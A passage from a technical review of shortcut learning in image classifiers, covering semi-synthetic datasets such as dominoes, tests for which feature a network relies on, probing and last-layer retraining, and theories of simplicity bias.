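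When the easy feature was only weakly predictive, the five-layer network relied on the hard one. Once the easy feature's predictivity reached 0.8, the network preferred it, even though the hard feature was right 90% of the time. Predictive strength can explain the half-image result, where the code is the better predictor, but it can't explain this preference for the easy feature.

The experiment had only 256 training examples, which calls for some caution. The two features erred independently, so with predictivities of 0.8 for the easy feature and 0.9 for the hard one, they disagree in 26% of cases, or about 67 examples. The hard feature is right in about 46 of these and the easy one in about 20. That is enough evidence to favour the hard feature, but it is not a large sample for learning a nonlinear rule.

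Training time also affected which feature the network relied on more. In runs where the easy feature had a predictivity of 0.65, a decoder could recover it from the untrained network about 75% of the time, but did no better than chance on the hard feature. The network learned the easy feature first, then came to use the hard one more and the easy one less. If the experimenters had stopped early, they would have wrongly concluded that the network relied more on the easy feature. Experimenters should therefore save the network at several points during training.

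When a network relied on the easy feature, the hard one became difficult to recover. Even decoders with a hidden layer, trained on 2,048 examples, did little better than linear ones. Comparing networks' internal vectors as a whole could also be misleading. Hermann and Lampinen trained one network to report both features, and its vectors closely resembled those of a network trained with a perfectly predictive easy feature.

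### Dominoes: a digit stacked on a photograph

The most widely used paired-image dataset comes from Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. Each image joins a handwritten MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph, one above the other, and later researchers call such images dominoes. Every image in the first class pairs a zero with a car, and every image in the second pairs a one with a truck. MNIST digits are smaller than CIFAR-10 photographs and have a single grey channel, so Shah and colleagues added a black border and copied the grey values into all three colour channels. Each combined image is 64 pixels high and 32 wide.

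The training set has 50,000 dominoes, but CIFAR-10 contains only 10,000 training photographs of cars and trucks, so each photograph must appear about five times on average, presumably with different digit images. This repetition could slightly favour the photograph, because the same truck stays constant while the digit image beside it changes, but it did not help in practice.

Shah and colleagues trained four standard image networks, including ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, and all reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then randomised one half of the test images at a time, replacing it with the same half of another image drawn regardless of class. Randomising the digits reduced performance to chance, while randomising the photographs changed neither performance nor the distribution of the networks' output scores. The photographs were still usable, since GoogLeNet, one of the four networks,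 reached 95.4% when trained on the cars and trucks alone. The result also held for two other pairings, one with different digits and one with aeroplanes and ships.

*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) reports nearly the same outcome. Accuracy fell to 48% with randomised digits and stayed at 99.9% with randomised photographs, with or without a training penalty favouring simple functions. Networks can learn more about the photograph, however. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, ran repeated rounds of a training method designed to make networks learn more varied features. Probes recovered substantially more about the CIFAR photograph from the middle layers of late-round networks than from those of early-round networks.

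Dominoes share a weakness with the half-image dataset. The digit predicts the label nearly perfectly and the photograph predicts it about 95% of the time, so a sensible classifier would also rely on the digit. Shah and colleagues addressed this in a separate experiment with artificial vectors of 50 numbers. One number carried a simple feature, positive for one class and negative for the other, with enough noise that it predicted the label only 95% of the time. Each of the others carried a "slab" feature, in which the two classes occupy seven alternating bands along a line. A slab predicts the label perfectly, but a classifier needs six linear pieces to use it.

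Fully connected networks trained on 40,000 such vectors scored about 95% on new ones, and randomising the simple feature reduced their accuracy to 50%. They had made no use of the slabs, although the same networks reached 100% once the experimenters removed the simple feature. Varying the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not change this. The finding agrees with Hermann and Lampinen's and rests on far more data, so a shortage of examples is an unlikely explanation for both. But the vectors are artificial, so neither experiment shows a network relying on a weaker cue when a photograph would predict the label better.

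Anyone rebuilding the vectors should follow the paper's main text, where a noise setting of 0.1 makes 10% of the simple feature's values uninformative. The formula in the appendix swaps the informative and uninformative proportions, so 90% of the values would be uninformative and the feature would predict only 55% of labels correctly.

### Choosing how often the features agree

In the original dominoes, the digit and the photograph always agree. This suits a transfer experiment, because the backing paper in the catalogue also always predicts the correct label, and the source data contain no counterexamples. In many later versions, the digit and the photograph sometimes disagree, so the experiment tests whether the network learns from counterexamples.

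In *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation Using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) extended the dominoes to all ten CIFAR-10 classes, each with its own digit. The label is the class of the photograph, and the digit matches it in 95%, 99% or 100% of training images. They tested the networks on photographs from another dataset, STL-10, paired with random digits. A network trained from random weights scored 18%, 12% and 11% respectively, where guessing would give 10%. Including a mismatched digit in one of every twenty training images therefore improved its accuracy very little.

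*HSFM* (2026) uses a weaker shortcut. Its training set pairs 3,592 cars with a zero and 398 with a one, so the digit matches the class for 90% of cars. The test set has 490 of each. A network that uses only the digit scores 50% there, so ordinary test accuracy is enough to detect reliance on the shortcut.

The optimiser can affect which features a network learns, even at a fixed agreement rate. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, with plain stochastic gradient descent on dominoes whose digit matches the label 95% of the time. Adam led to richer features, and to better results when the digit stopped being reliable. Training schemes that use different optimisers are therefore hard to compare on such a dataset.

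Testing only an extreme setting reveals little about a training scheme. Several quite different schemes might all ignore the photograph if the code's classes lie twenty standard errors apart, and they might all learn it if the code is very weak. In either case the experiment would rank them equal. It is more informative to find the intermediate strength at which each scheme switches from one feature to the other. Liu and colleagues' comparison separated MeRLin from fine-tuning and joint training, but it cannot show how much weaker the code would have to be before the other two also succeeded. Repeating the experiment with four or five patch sizes, and separately with four or five agreement rates, would show this.

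### Training the single-feature controls

Each setting needs a network trained on the photograph alone and another trained on the shortcut alone. Their held-out accuracies measure the predictivity that this architecture can extract from each feature, which may be well below the theoretical figure. The number of training steps each network needs is a rough guide to its feature's availability. Shah and colleagues' 95.4% for photographs alone is a control of this kind. Without it, a reader could suppose that the networks ignored the photographs because they could not learn from them.

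A third control randomises both features, so the network should score at chance. If it scores higher, the images contain an unintended clue, such as a border whose width varies with the class.

It also helps to assign codes to classes in a new random order for each run, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky assignment. In CIFAR-10's usual numbering, cats are class 3 and dogs are class 5, so the half-image code gives these easily confused animals quite different brightnesses. A different order might give them adjacent brightnesses, and a weakened code would then make them as easy to confuse as the photographs do.

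### Augmentations that break the design

Most image training uses augmentation, which alters each image at random every time the network sees it. The usual alterations leave a photograph recognisable but can move, cut off or overwrite an artificial feature. Shah and colleagues used no augmentation on their dominoes, and Hermann and Lampinen did not crop their pictures.

Flips are harmful when they swap the regions. A left-right flip does not affect the half-image code, but it swaps the halves of a side-by-side design. In the dataset with common and rare classes described earlier, the labelled object of a common class is always on the left, but random flips could put it on either side. An up-down flip moves the half-image pattern to the top, so a test that blanks the lower half would remove the photograph and leave the pattern.

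Random cropping does the most damage to small patches. A common recipe for CIFAR-10 adds a four-pixel border and takes a random 32 × 32 crop, which shifts the image by up to four pixels in each direction. The lower half of the image loses at most a quarter of its rows and still encodes the label almost perfectly. A 4 × 4 patch in the corner disappears completely from 21% of the crops, and a 2 × 2 patch from 56%. The usual ImageNet recipe is harsher because it can keep as little as 8% of the image. If a photograph filled only half the image, many of these crops would still contain nothing else, so the network would have to learn from the photograph regardless of what the experimenter intended.

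Changes of brightness or colour distort the code directly. Multiplying an image's brightness by a random factor between 0.6 and 1.4 moves the average for class 5 to anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, which covers the codes for classes 3 to 7. Converting an image to grey removes a cue that depends on hue. Both changes leave the outline of a truck mostly intact, so they favour the photograph over the code.

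The simplest remedy is to augment the photograph first and insert the code afterwards. The code then stays intact, but it is the only part of the image that never varies, which may make it even easier to learn. If the augmentation has to cover the whole image, the experimenter should apply it to the single-feature controls as well, because the predictivity calculated for the clean images may not hold for the augmented ones.

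## Measuring which feature the network learned

Accuracy on new source images cannot show which feature a network learned, because either feature gives the right answer. There are three separate questions: whether the source head uses the feature, whether the feature is present in the extractor even if the head doesn't use it, and whether a head trained on the few available target examples can use it. In the catalogue example, the network might sort photographs by backing paper alone while its extractor still carries some information about outlines. That information might or might not be clear enough for a head fitted to five hundred snapshots to use.

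### Masked, randomised and conflict tests

Masked, randomised and conflict tests all measure which features the source head uses. A masked test removes one feature from the image. A randomised test keeps both features but breaks the match between them, for example by giving each photograph the pattern of a class drawn at random. In a conflict test, the features always indicate different classes, and the experimenter counts how many predictions match each feature's class.

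In their randomised tests on dominoes, Shah and colleagues compared the network's output scores as well as its accuracy. If the network ignores a feature, scrambling that feature should leave the scores essentially identical. This is stricter than requiring unchanged accuracy, because a feature can shift the scores without changing any answer.

With ten classes, a random replacement matches the label 10% of the time. The table gives the expected scores, in per cent, if the pattern always identifies the class and the photograph does so 80% of the time. It includes two kinds of network that use both features. A "mixed" network follows the pattern on a random half of the images and the photograph on the rest. A "fallback" network follows the pattern whenever there is one and the photograph otherwise.

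| Test | Scored against | Pattern only | Photograph only | Mixed | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered source images | either | 100 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| Pattern masked | photograph | 10 | 80 | 45 to 80 | 80 |
| Photograph masked | pattern | 100 | 10 | 55 to 100 | 100 |
| Pattern randomised | photograph | 10 | 80 | 45 | 10 |
| Photograph randomised | pattern | 100 | 10 | 55 | 100 |
| Conflict | pattern | 100 | 2 | 51 | 100 |
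| Conflict | photograph | 0 | 80 | 40 | 0 |

The ranges arise because a mixed network's masked score depends on how it treats a blank region. The 2% is due to chance, since the photograph-only network misclassifies 20% of images and about a ninth of those errors happen to match the pattern's class. A real network would combine the evidence from the photograph and the pattern instead of picking one at random, so it would probably score above 90% on unaltered images. The two randomised rows can use the same set of images, scored first against the photograph's class and then against the pattern's.

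The pattern-only and fallback networks differ only in the row where the pattern is masked. In that row, the fallback network looks exactly like a network that ignores the pattern, so a masked test on its own can hide a network's reliance on the pattern.

A network can fall back on a second feature when the first is missing. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds images whose backgrounds always matched the bird. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the network classified worst. It was 38.4% on test images with mixed backgrounds and 94% on the same birds against plain grey, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start.

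Kirichenko and colleagues also found a likely reason. A Waterbirds network's score for a class on a full image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. If the background contributes more, it determines the prediction whenever the two disagree. Without the background, only the bird's contribution remains, which is enough for a correct answer.

Conflict tests have a longer history in research on shape and texture. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced images in which an object's outline comes from one class and its texture from another. A network's shape bias is the share of these images that it classifies by shape. Kirichenko and colleagues report a shape bias of 21.4% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They then kept the extractor unchanged and replaced only the last layer, fitting the new one to ImageNet pictures with altered textures,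 and the shape bias rose to 34.0%. A conflict test therefore measures the head and the extractor together, so a low score does not prove that the extractor lacks the feature.

### When the blank half acts as a code

Masking can also make a network look worse than it is. Liu and colleagues describe the fill for the removed half as zeros in their main text and as the grey (0.485, 0.456, 0.406) in their appendix. The two descriptions are consistent if the training code subtracts these values from every pixel, which is common practice.

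The three values average 0.449, which is about halfway between the average brightness that the pattern uses to code class 4, deer (0.4), and class 5, dogs (0.5). The blank is therefore itself a shortcut value, and it would push a network that uses both features towards those two classes on every image in dataset A.

For example, suppose a network adds up points for each class. The photograph gives the correct class 3 points on half of the images and 1 point on another 30%. On the remaining 20%, it gives 3 points to a wrong class. From the photograph alone, the network is right 80% of the time. If the grey half then adds 2 points each to deer and dog, the network still classifies 80% of deer and dog photographs correctly. In the other eight classes, the correct answers that had only 1 point now lose, and accuracy drops to 50%. Overall accuracy falls to 56%, although the network's ability to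 recognise objects has not changed.

This is an inference from the published settings, and nobody appears to have measured the effect. If it is real, joint training's 46% score on A understates what the network had learned. The pre-trained network's near-chance score is also less conclusive than it looks, because a network whose pattern detector outweighs everything else would always answer "deer" or "dog" and score 10%, whatever it had learned about objects. That network's failure on the target photographs, which contain no grey halves, is stronger evidence against it.

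The quickest check is to count how many predictions on A are deer or dogs, which needs no new training. If the blank acts as a code, the share will be far more than 20%. A more thorough check fills the lower half with constants from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. Predictions that drift from class 0 to class 9 as the fill gets brighter would confirm the problem, while a stable score would rule it out for the masked test.

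The other check is to use patterns from random classes as the fill. Together, these push predictions evenly toward all ten classes, though each one has a stronger effect than an intermediate grey because a genuine pattern is a clearer signal. The lower half of an unrelated photograph is also worth trying as a fill, because it resembles what the target images contain.

Dominoes have the same weakness. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that the network may mistake a black square in place of the digit for a one, because a one has fewer white pixels than a zero.

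### Interventions and invariance

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) gives these tests a formal basis. It assumes that hidden variables z = (z₁, …, z_m) determine each image and its label, and that each image corresponds to exactly one z. In the half-image design, one variable would set the pattern and the others would set the contents of the photograph.

A unit intervention sets a single variable zᵢ to a chosen value α and leaves the others alone. Running the process forwards again gives a counterfactual image, such as the same frog with the pattern for ships. A network is invariant to interventions on zᵢ if they do not increase its loss:

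L(original images) = average over α of L(images with zᵢ set to α)

Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same set of interventions. By this definition, a network that uses the pattern and one that uses the photograph are dissimilar even if their source accuracies are identical. In practice, a network's performance is rarely exactly the same with and without an intervention, so the experimenter has to decide how large a difference counts as a failure of invariance. The spread between training runs is a sensible guide.

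The definition leads to four test sets. One keeps the artificial cue, one removes it, one randomises it, and one keeps the cue but replaces the underlying image with one from a random class. A network that ignores the cue should score equally on the first three test sets and near chance on the fourth. Lubana and colleagues applied these tests to three datasets. In the first, the position of a 3 × 3 box on a CIFAR-10 photograph indicates the class. The second uses CIFAR-100, and the colour of the box indicates the first digit of the class number while its position indicates the second digit. The third joins CIFAR-10 photographs to pictures of clothing.

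One fine-tuned network in the CIFAR-10 experiments scored 75.7% without the cue but only 23.6% with a random cue. It scored 83.4% on random images, where only the cue gives the answer. This network, too, relied mostly on the cue when there was one and fell back on the photograph when there wasn't. This makes sense because only 60% of the pre-training images carried a cue, so the network had to learn something about the photographs to classify the rest.

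Lubana and colleagues also argue that testing one variable at a time is enough, since a network invariant to two interventions separately must be invariant to both together. This is doubtful when features are redundant. Suppose an image contains three cues that all match the label, and a network takes their majority vote. Scrambling any one cue leaves two correct votes, so accuracy does not change, but scrambling two at once lowers it. The framework assumes that hidden variables vary independently, which is false of cues that all match the label. A dataset with more than two features therefore needs tests that scramble several at once.

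### Decoders on frozen layers

Decoders address the second question, whether a feature is present in the extractor. The experimenter trains a new classifier, usually a linear one, to predict the feature from the frozen network's internal vectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, treats high decoder accuracy as evidence that the vectors contain information about a property, but stresses that it does not show whether the network depends on that information.

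The decoder must be trained on images in which one feature does not predict the other. A decoder trained on the ordinary half-image data could predict the object's class perfectly from the pattern, so its accuracy would not show whether the network had learned the object. Hermann and Lampinen trained their image decoders on pictures with unrelated features, and Kirichenko and colleagues used sets with equal numbers of images for every combination of features.

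A decoding score also needs a baseline, such as the score from an untrained network, since random filters preserve much of the image. Kirichenko and colleagues used a more demanding baseline for dominoes. They trained a network on the digit half alone, froze it, and tested how well a new last layer could classify the other half. Accuracy was 92.5% when the other half contained sevens and nines, 92.1% for coats and dresses, and 61.4% for cars and trucks. The frozen network never needed to recognise clothes, so only accuracy above 92.1% on coats and dresses is evidence that a network learned about clothes from the dominoes.

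A decoder can also score well by memorising. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard check in language research, a control task that gives each word a random label. A decoder that does well on random labels has memorised individual words, so its success on real labels proves little. The same check could be used with dominoes, because each photograph appears several times beside different digits. The experimenter would give each photograph a random class, train the decoder on some dominoes, and test it on others containing the same photographs.

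*Beyond Decodability* (2026) lists other known problems, including that a score may reflect the decoder's design more than the network, and that scores are hard to compare between tasks. The design includes tuning; for example, Hermann and Lampinen tried 36 combinations of learning rate and weight decay for each of their image decoders and kept the best.

### Retraining only the last layer

Last-layer retraining uses a decoder to repair a network that relies on a shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues train a network normally, discard its head, freeze the extractor, and fit a new linear head to a small dataset in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Because this dataset may have few images relative to the length of the feature vector, they add a penalty that drives many of the head's weights to zero, and they average the heads fitted to ten random balanced subsets.

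On the standard Waterbirds data, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, matching the best methods that retrain the whole network. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities and gender is the shortcut, it rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. The extractors evidently contained the right feature, but the original heads gave too much weight to the wrong one.

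The Waterbirds and CelebA networks started from ImageNet weights, however, so they may have learned features of birds or hair before the training that introduced the shortcut. This would be a serious confound in a transfer experiment, which tests what a network learned from the source task. The experiments with digits avoid it by starting from random weights. In one, each of five colours corresponded to a pair of digits. When colour always matched the label, the network's worst-group accuracy was 0%, and a new last layer raised it to 77.3%. With no colour correlation, an ordinary network reached 94.5%. Digits are easy enough that a new last layer on an untrained extractor might also score well, so the result would be more convincing with that baseline.

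Hermann and Lampinen's XOR experiments gave the opposite result: even nonlinear decoders largely failed to recover the unused feature. Poor decoders probably don't explain this, since the same decoders could recover the feature from networks that used it. An extractor can lose a feature that combines several inputs even when each input is still mostly recoverable. In these experiments, a decoder could recover a single input position about 80% of the time, but the XOR depends on two positions. If the errors are independent, combining two such guesses gives the right answer only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time.

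The two sets of results are compatible. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that a new head can recover the unused feature if the shortcut is less than perfectly reliable, or if the two features are not too different in complexity. Dominoes with cars and trucks and a perfectly reliable digit meets neither condition. Decoding the photograph from a network trained on that dataset worked about as well as decoding it from the network trained on digits alone, so the network had apparently learned almost nothing about vehicles. The half-image dataset is similar, with a shortcut that is almost perfect and far simpler than the object. Last-layer retraining succeeds in many practical cases, but that is little reason to expect a network pre-trained on AB to contain an unused object detector.

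The new head can also be a source of error. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it could improve worst-group accuracy but remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Decodable information that has no effect

An experimenter must change a network's internal vectors and watch the output to find out whether the network uses what a decoder finds. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used both activation patching and linear decoders on a vision transformer trained to count black shapes. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and keeps a vector for each, plus one summary vector that the head reads at the end. For activation patching, they copied single vectors from one image's run into another's.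 They separately trained the linear decoders to predict the count.

In the final layers, decoders recovered the count from the vectors for the shapes' patches more than 90% of the time, but swapping those vectors did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, decoders did poorly on the patch vectors, yet copying one from an image with two shapes into an image with one shape changed the prediction from one to two. Decoders also recovered the count from the summary vector more than 90% of the time by the middle layers, although swapping it changed the answer only near the end of the network. The experiment covers one network and very simple images, so the exact layers may differ in other networks.

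Another method, amnesic probing, removes information instead of swapping it. The experimenter finds the direction in the vectors that the decoder uses, deletes it, and measures how much performance drops. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reviews this method and reports that decoder accuracy need not reflect how much a task depends on the information. In the half-image design, randomising one half of the input is an easier way to test whether the network's output depends on that half. Patching and removal are worth the extra effort for finding where in the network the dependence arises.

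### Target accuracy

Only training on the target task can show whether a feature is usable there. A decoder trained on tens of thousands of images may detect a faint signal that a head trained on 500 would miss. Training the decoder twice, once on a large sample and once on a sample the size of the target set, gives a rough idea of how much sample size matters before any transfer.

If an extractor does badly under linear probing and well under fine-tuning, the good result may owe little to the source task. Both scores need the target-only, A and B reference points from the original experiment. A convenient summary is the share of the possible benefit that a scheme achieves:

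(accuracy from AB − accuracy from B) / (accuracy from A − accuracy from B)

If pre-training on A gave 60% on the target, B 40% and AB 45%, the share would be a quarter. The ratio becomes unstable when A and B give similar results, but the dataset is then unsuitable for the comparison.

Good target accuracy does not prove that the network learned the intended feature. The extractor trained only on digits also performed well on coats and dresses, presumably because stroke and edge detectors are useful for both. Poor target accuracy may mean that the feature is missing, or that it is present but too weakly encoded to be picked up from the target data. Decoding helps distinguish these two explanations.

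### t-SNE plots and attribution maps

t-SNE plots depend on distances between vectors, and a feature can be fully usable while hardly affecting those distances. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, trained a small network to report an easy feature and a hard one separately. It learned both perfectly. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for more than half of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. A plot of the directions with the most variance showed clear clusters for the easy feature and no visible trace of the hard one.

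Lampinen and colleagues did not test t-SNE, but the same problem probably applies, since a feature with 5% of the variance has little effect on which points are neighbours. A t-SNE map without clusters is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent. The earlier study behind these results, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), found similar imbalances between features learned earlier and later, and between common and rare ones.

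In the half-image experiment, Liu and colleagues used a perplexity of 80, which is roughly the number of neighbours t-SNE uses for each point. Their 500 target photographs include only about 50 per class, so each point's neighbourhood had to extend into other classes. If the map of test photographs contained more points per class, the two maps are not strictly comparable.

For real image collections, Liu and colleagues also report the ratio of within-class to between-class variance, which is low when classes are well separated. This ratio is easier to compare across networks than a picture, but it shares the weakness that Lampinen and colleagues describe. Irrelevant high-variance features raise it even if a linear head could ignore them.

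Attribution maps colour each pixel by its apparent importance to a prediction, usually measured as how much a small change in the pixel would change the output. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) reviews evidence that such maps are fragile. Two images that look identical can produce opposite importance scores, and one can alter a map drastically without changing the prediction.

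Attribution maps are especially poorly suited to the half-image pattern. The network can recover the code from the mean of 1,536 values, so changing one value by 0.1 moves the mean by less than 0.0001. A map might therefore show the lower half as faint and a few sharp edges in the photograph as bright, even for a network that uses only the pattern. Attribution maps can help an experimenter look for an unknown shortcut in natural images, but in a semi-synthetic dataset the shortcut is known and the experimenter can randomise it.

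### A minimum reporting set

Repeated runs matter most at intermediate settings, where a network could learn either feature. In Kirichenko and colleagues' coloured digits, the standard deviation over three runs was 1.0 percentage point without a colour correlation and 7.2 points when colour matched the label 90% of the time. At 99.5%, every run scored zero. If two training schemes each had a standard deviation of 7.2 points over three runs, the difference between their means would have a standard error of about 6 points, so a 10-point advantage could easily be luck. Hermann and Lampinen used five runs per condition, a reasonable minimum that would reduce the standard error in this example to about 4.6 points.

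A report on an experiment of this kind should include at least the following, as numbers and not only as a chart.

1. Source accuracy on unaltered images, with each feature masked and with each feature randomised, plus the share of conflict images on which the prediction follows each feature.
2. The exact fill for each masked test, and the scores for at least two other fills.
3. The same scores for networks trained on each feature alone.
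4. Decoder accuracy for both features, with the layer, the type of decoder and the number of training images, next to the results for an untrained network and a shortcut-only network.
5. Target accuracy after linear probing and after fine-tuning, with the target-only, A and B reference points.
6. The mean and standard deviation of every score over at least five seeds, repeating the source training each time and not just the final head.

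## What theory predicts the network will choose

Test scores measure what a network has already learned, but predicting what it will learn from a new dataset requires a theory of which features training favours. Liu and colleagues solved a simple model in which pre-training has no preference for the shortcut but still misses the transferable feature. In experiments, however, networks consistently favour the shortcut, and explaining this requires theories of simplicity bias and availability.

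### A model with several equally good features

Liu and colleagues replace images with lists of d numbers, x₁ to x_d, and use a network with two layers:

f(x) = θ₁(φ₁·x)² + … + θ_m(φ_m·x)²

The extractor forms m weighted sums of the inputs and squares them, and the head adds the squares with weights θ. In the source task, the label y is 0 a third of the time and 1 otherwise. The first k inputs are all 0 when y is 0, and each is −1 or 1 at random when y is 1. So y = x_j² for every j up to k, and any one of these inputs is enough to solve the task. The remaining inputs take the values −1, 0 and 1 at random and are useless. In the target task, y = x₁² and all the other inputs are random. In the catalogue example, x₁ would be the outline of the object, and x₂ to x_k would be the backing paper and any other cues that predict the label perfectly but exist only in the studio.

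The model assumes unlimited source data. Training minimises the squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights, and the theorems describe the networks that reach this minimum.

Under the penalty, the best source network uses exactly one of the k inputs. Splitting the output equally between two hidden units would raise the penalty by a factor of 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. Mixing two inputs in one unit causes errors, because (x₁ + x₂)²/2 is either 0 or 2 when the label is 1. Since the k inputs are interchangeable, pre-training selects x₁ with probability 1/k.

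### Why pre-training and joint training fail in the model

The first theorem covers linear probing and joint training. It says that there are constants c and ε, both above zero, such that if the number of target examples n_t is at most cd:

- after pre-training and linear probing, L_target ≥ ε with probability at least 1 − 1/k
- after joint training, L_target ≥ ε with probability at least 1 − 4e^(−Ω(d)), where Ω(d) grows at least in proportion to d

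Linear probing fails whenever the network has learned the wrong input in pre-training. The new head can only rescale x_j², which is unrelated to the target label, so its squared error is at least 10/27 (about 0.37). A constant prediction of 2/3 would have an error of only 0.22, but the head has no constant term and so cannot produce it. More target data would not help, and the source data is already unlimited. Liu and colleagues add that fine-tuning both layers leads to the same solution as training on the target alone, so it overfits.

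Joint training fails because the network can memorise the target training examples while incurring only a small penalty on its weights. A hidden unit can give small weights to all d inputs so that their weighted sum equals x₁ on every target training example but not on new ones. The length of this weight vector is provably at most proportional to √(n_t/d), so the penalty is small when there are few target examples.

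Liu and colleagues do not give a value for c, but the penalties in their proof allow a rough estimate. If λ is small, the penalty for one unit that reads x₁ for both tasks is 2.38λ. The penalty for separate units is 1.89λ for the source plus about 1.89λ(n_t/d)^(2/3) for the memorised target, which is a smaller total when n_t is below about 13% of d. With d = 1,000, a jointly trained network would memorise up to about 130 target examples without learning x₁. The proof puts no condition on α, which supports the earlier argument that reweighting the two losses is unlikely to help.

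### Why MeRLin needs few target examples

In the second theorem, MeRLin reaches L_target = 0 with probability at least 1 − ξ if λ is below some constant and n_t is more than a constant times log(k/ξ). This condition does not involve d, the number of inputs. The source loss has already narrowed the candidates to k extractors that each read one input, so the target examples are needed only to identify the right one.

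This takes few examples because a wrong input is unlikely to match many labels in a row. In the target data, the square of a wrong input is 1 two-thirds of the time, regardless of the label. It matches a given label with probability (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9, and n labels in a row with probability (5/9)ⁿ. With k = 10, there are nine wrong inputs. By the union bound, which adds their separate probabilities, the chance that at least one matches all n labels is at most 9 × (5/9)ⁿ. This is 0.045 for n = 9, so nine examples rule out all nine wrong inputs with 95% confidence. The same calculation gives 13 examples for k = 100 and 17 for k = 1,000.

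This count is a heuristic, not the theorem's constant. The proof requires at least 18 log(2/ξ) examples and at least 3 log(2k/ξ), using natural logarithms. With k = 10 and ξ = 0.05, these bounds are 67 and 18, so the guarantee needs 67 examples. The first bound ensures that fewer than half of the target labels are 0, so the part used to fit the head can't consist entirely of zeros. It doesn't depend on k, and at ξ = 0.05 the second bound exceeds it only when k is above about 100 million.

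The model differs greatly from a deep network trained on photographs, where no pixel equals the label, source data are finite, and gradient descent may stop far from the minimum of the penalised loss. The theorems prove that the failures in the half-image experiment can happen for the reasons Liu and colleagues gave, but they do not give sample sizes for real tasks.

### From indifference to preference

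In this model, the k features are equally predictive and equally easy to extract, so the theorem shows that the network favors none of them. With one transferable feature and one shortcut, the theorem guarantees only that linear probing fails half the time. Experimental results are much more one-sided. All four networks that Shah and colleagues trained on dominoes relied on the digit, which would happen one time in sixteen if each network were equally likely to rely on either feature.

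A small change to the model, which Liu and colleagues do not consider, produces a preference for one feature. Suppose x₂ takes the values −2 and 2 instead of −1 and 1. A hidden unit then needs only half the weight to use x₂, and by the formula in the proof, the penalty falls to (1/2)^(4/3), or about 40%, of the penalty for using x₁. Pre-training to the minimum would now always learn x₂, although x₁ predicts the source label equally well, which is the simplest form of availability. In deep networks, the preference also depends on how gradient descent reaches a solution.

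### Simplicity bias in a one-layer proof

Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity as the fewest linear pieces a classifier needs to get the best possible accuracy from it. They prove that a network with one hidden layer relies on the simpler of two features that each predict the label perfectly. In their data, the first input equals the label, −1 or 1. The second is a three-band version of the slab feature, with one class at 0 and the other at −1 or 1. All other inputs are noise.

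Training makes the first input's weight roughly √d times the second's, ignoring logarithmic factors. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) bases the proof on the gradients, which grow steadily for the first input, the simple feature, and fluctuate for the second, the complex one. Each gradient step changes a weight by roughly the average of label times input. For the first input, this product is always 1, so the changes add up. For the second, the two outer bands have the same label but opposite signs, so their contributions nearly cancel. When the first input's weights are large enough to bring the loss close to zero, the second's have barely changed.

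The proof assumes small initial weights, a fixed output layer, and a number of examples that grows at least as fast as d². It also assumes that both features predict the label perfectly, so it does not cover the experiments in which networks relied on a less accurate feature. For real objects such as trucks, there is no known way to count the linear pieces needed for recognition. Morwani and colleagues later gave a rigorous definition of simplicity bias, but like the proof, it covers only networks with one hidden layer.

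Other definitions of simplicity may not match this one. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists several that are not equivalent, including how slowly a function varies and how many linear regions a network divides its input into. The bias also depends on the optimiser and the architecture. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes a result for two-layer linear networks, in which ordinary gradient descent learns the components of a task one at a time, strongest first. Spectral gradient descent, a simplified version of the optimiser Muon, learns them all at the same speed, so the weak ones finish first. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites evidence that transformers have such an extreme simplicity bias that they fail to learn on some specially constructed noisy datasets. A theorem about one network and optimiser is therefore weak evidence about another.

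### Simplicity as description length

Marty and colleagues use a definition that applies to any network. They treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A rule that uses one feature has a total cost, in bits, of

L + N·D

where L is the length of the rule, N is the number of training images, and D is the average number of extra bits needed per image because the rule predicts imperfectly. A complex feature becomes worth learning once N exceeds the difference in L divided by the difference in D. If the rule for the outline is 20,000 bits longer than the rule for the paper but saves half a bit per image, the switch should come at 40,000 images.

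If both features predict equally well, D is the same for both and the network never switches. The half-image dataset favours the photograph even less, because the pattern is both simpler and more predictive. On this theory, no number of extra source images would make the network switch to the photograph. That fits the result of pre-training on AB and suggests an experimenter should make the pattern less reliable instead of collecting more data.

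To estimate L, Marty and colleagues train a network on growing subsets of the data, with every other feature shuffled, and add up the excess loss before it converges. By this measure, a rule is simple if the network learns it from few examples. Across their settings for coloured digits, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The theory compares rules that each use one feature, but real networks moved gradually from one feature to another. The features of their digits also sometimes indicate different classes, whereas in the half-image source data the pattern and the photograph always indicate the same class.

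### The neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel describes how training on one example changes a network's output on another. For inputs x and x′, and weights w_i, it is

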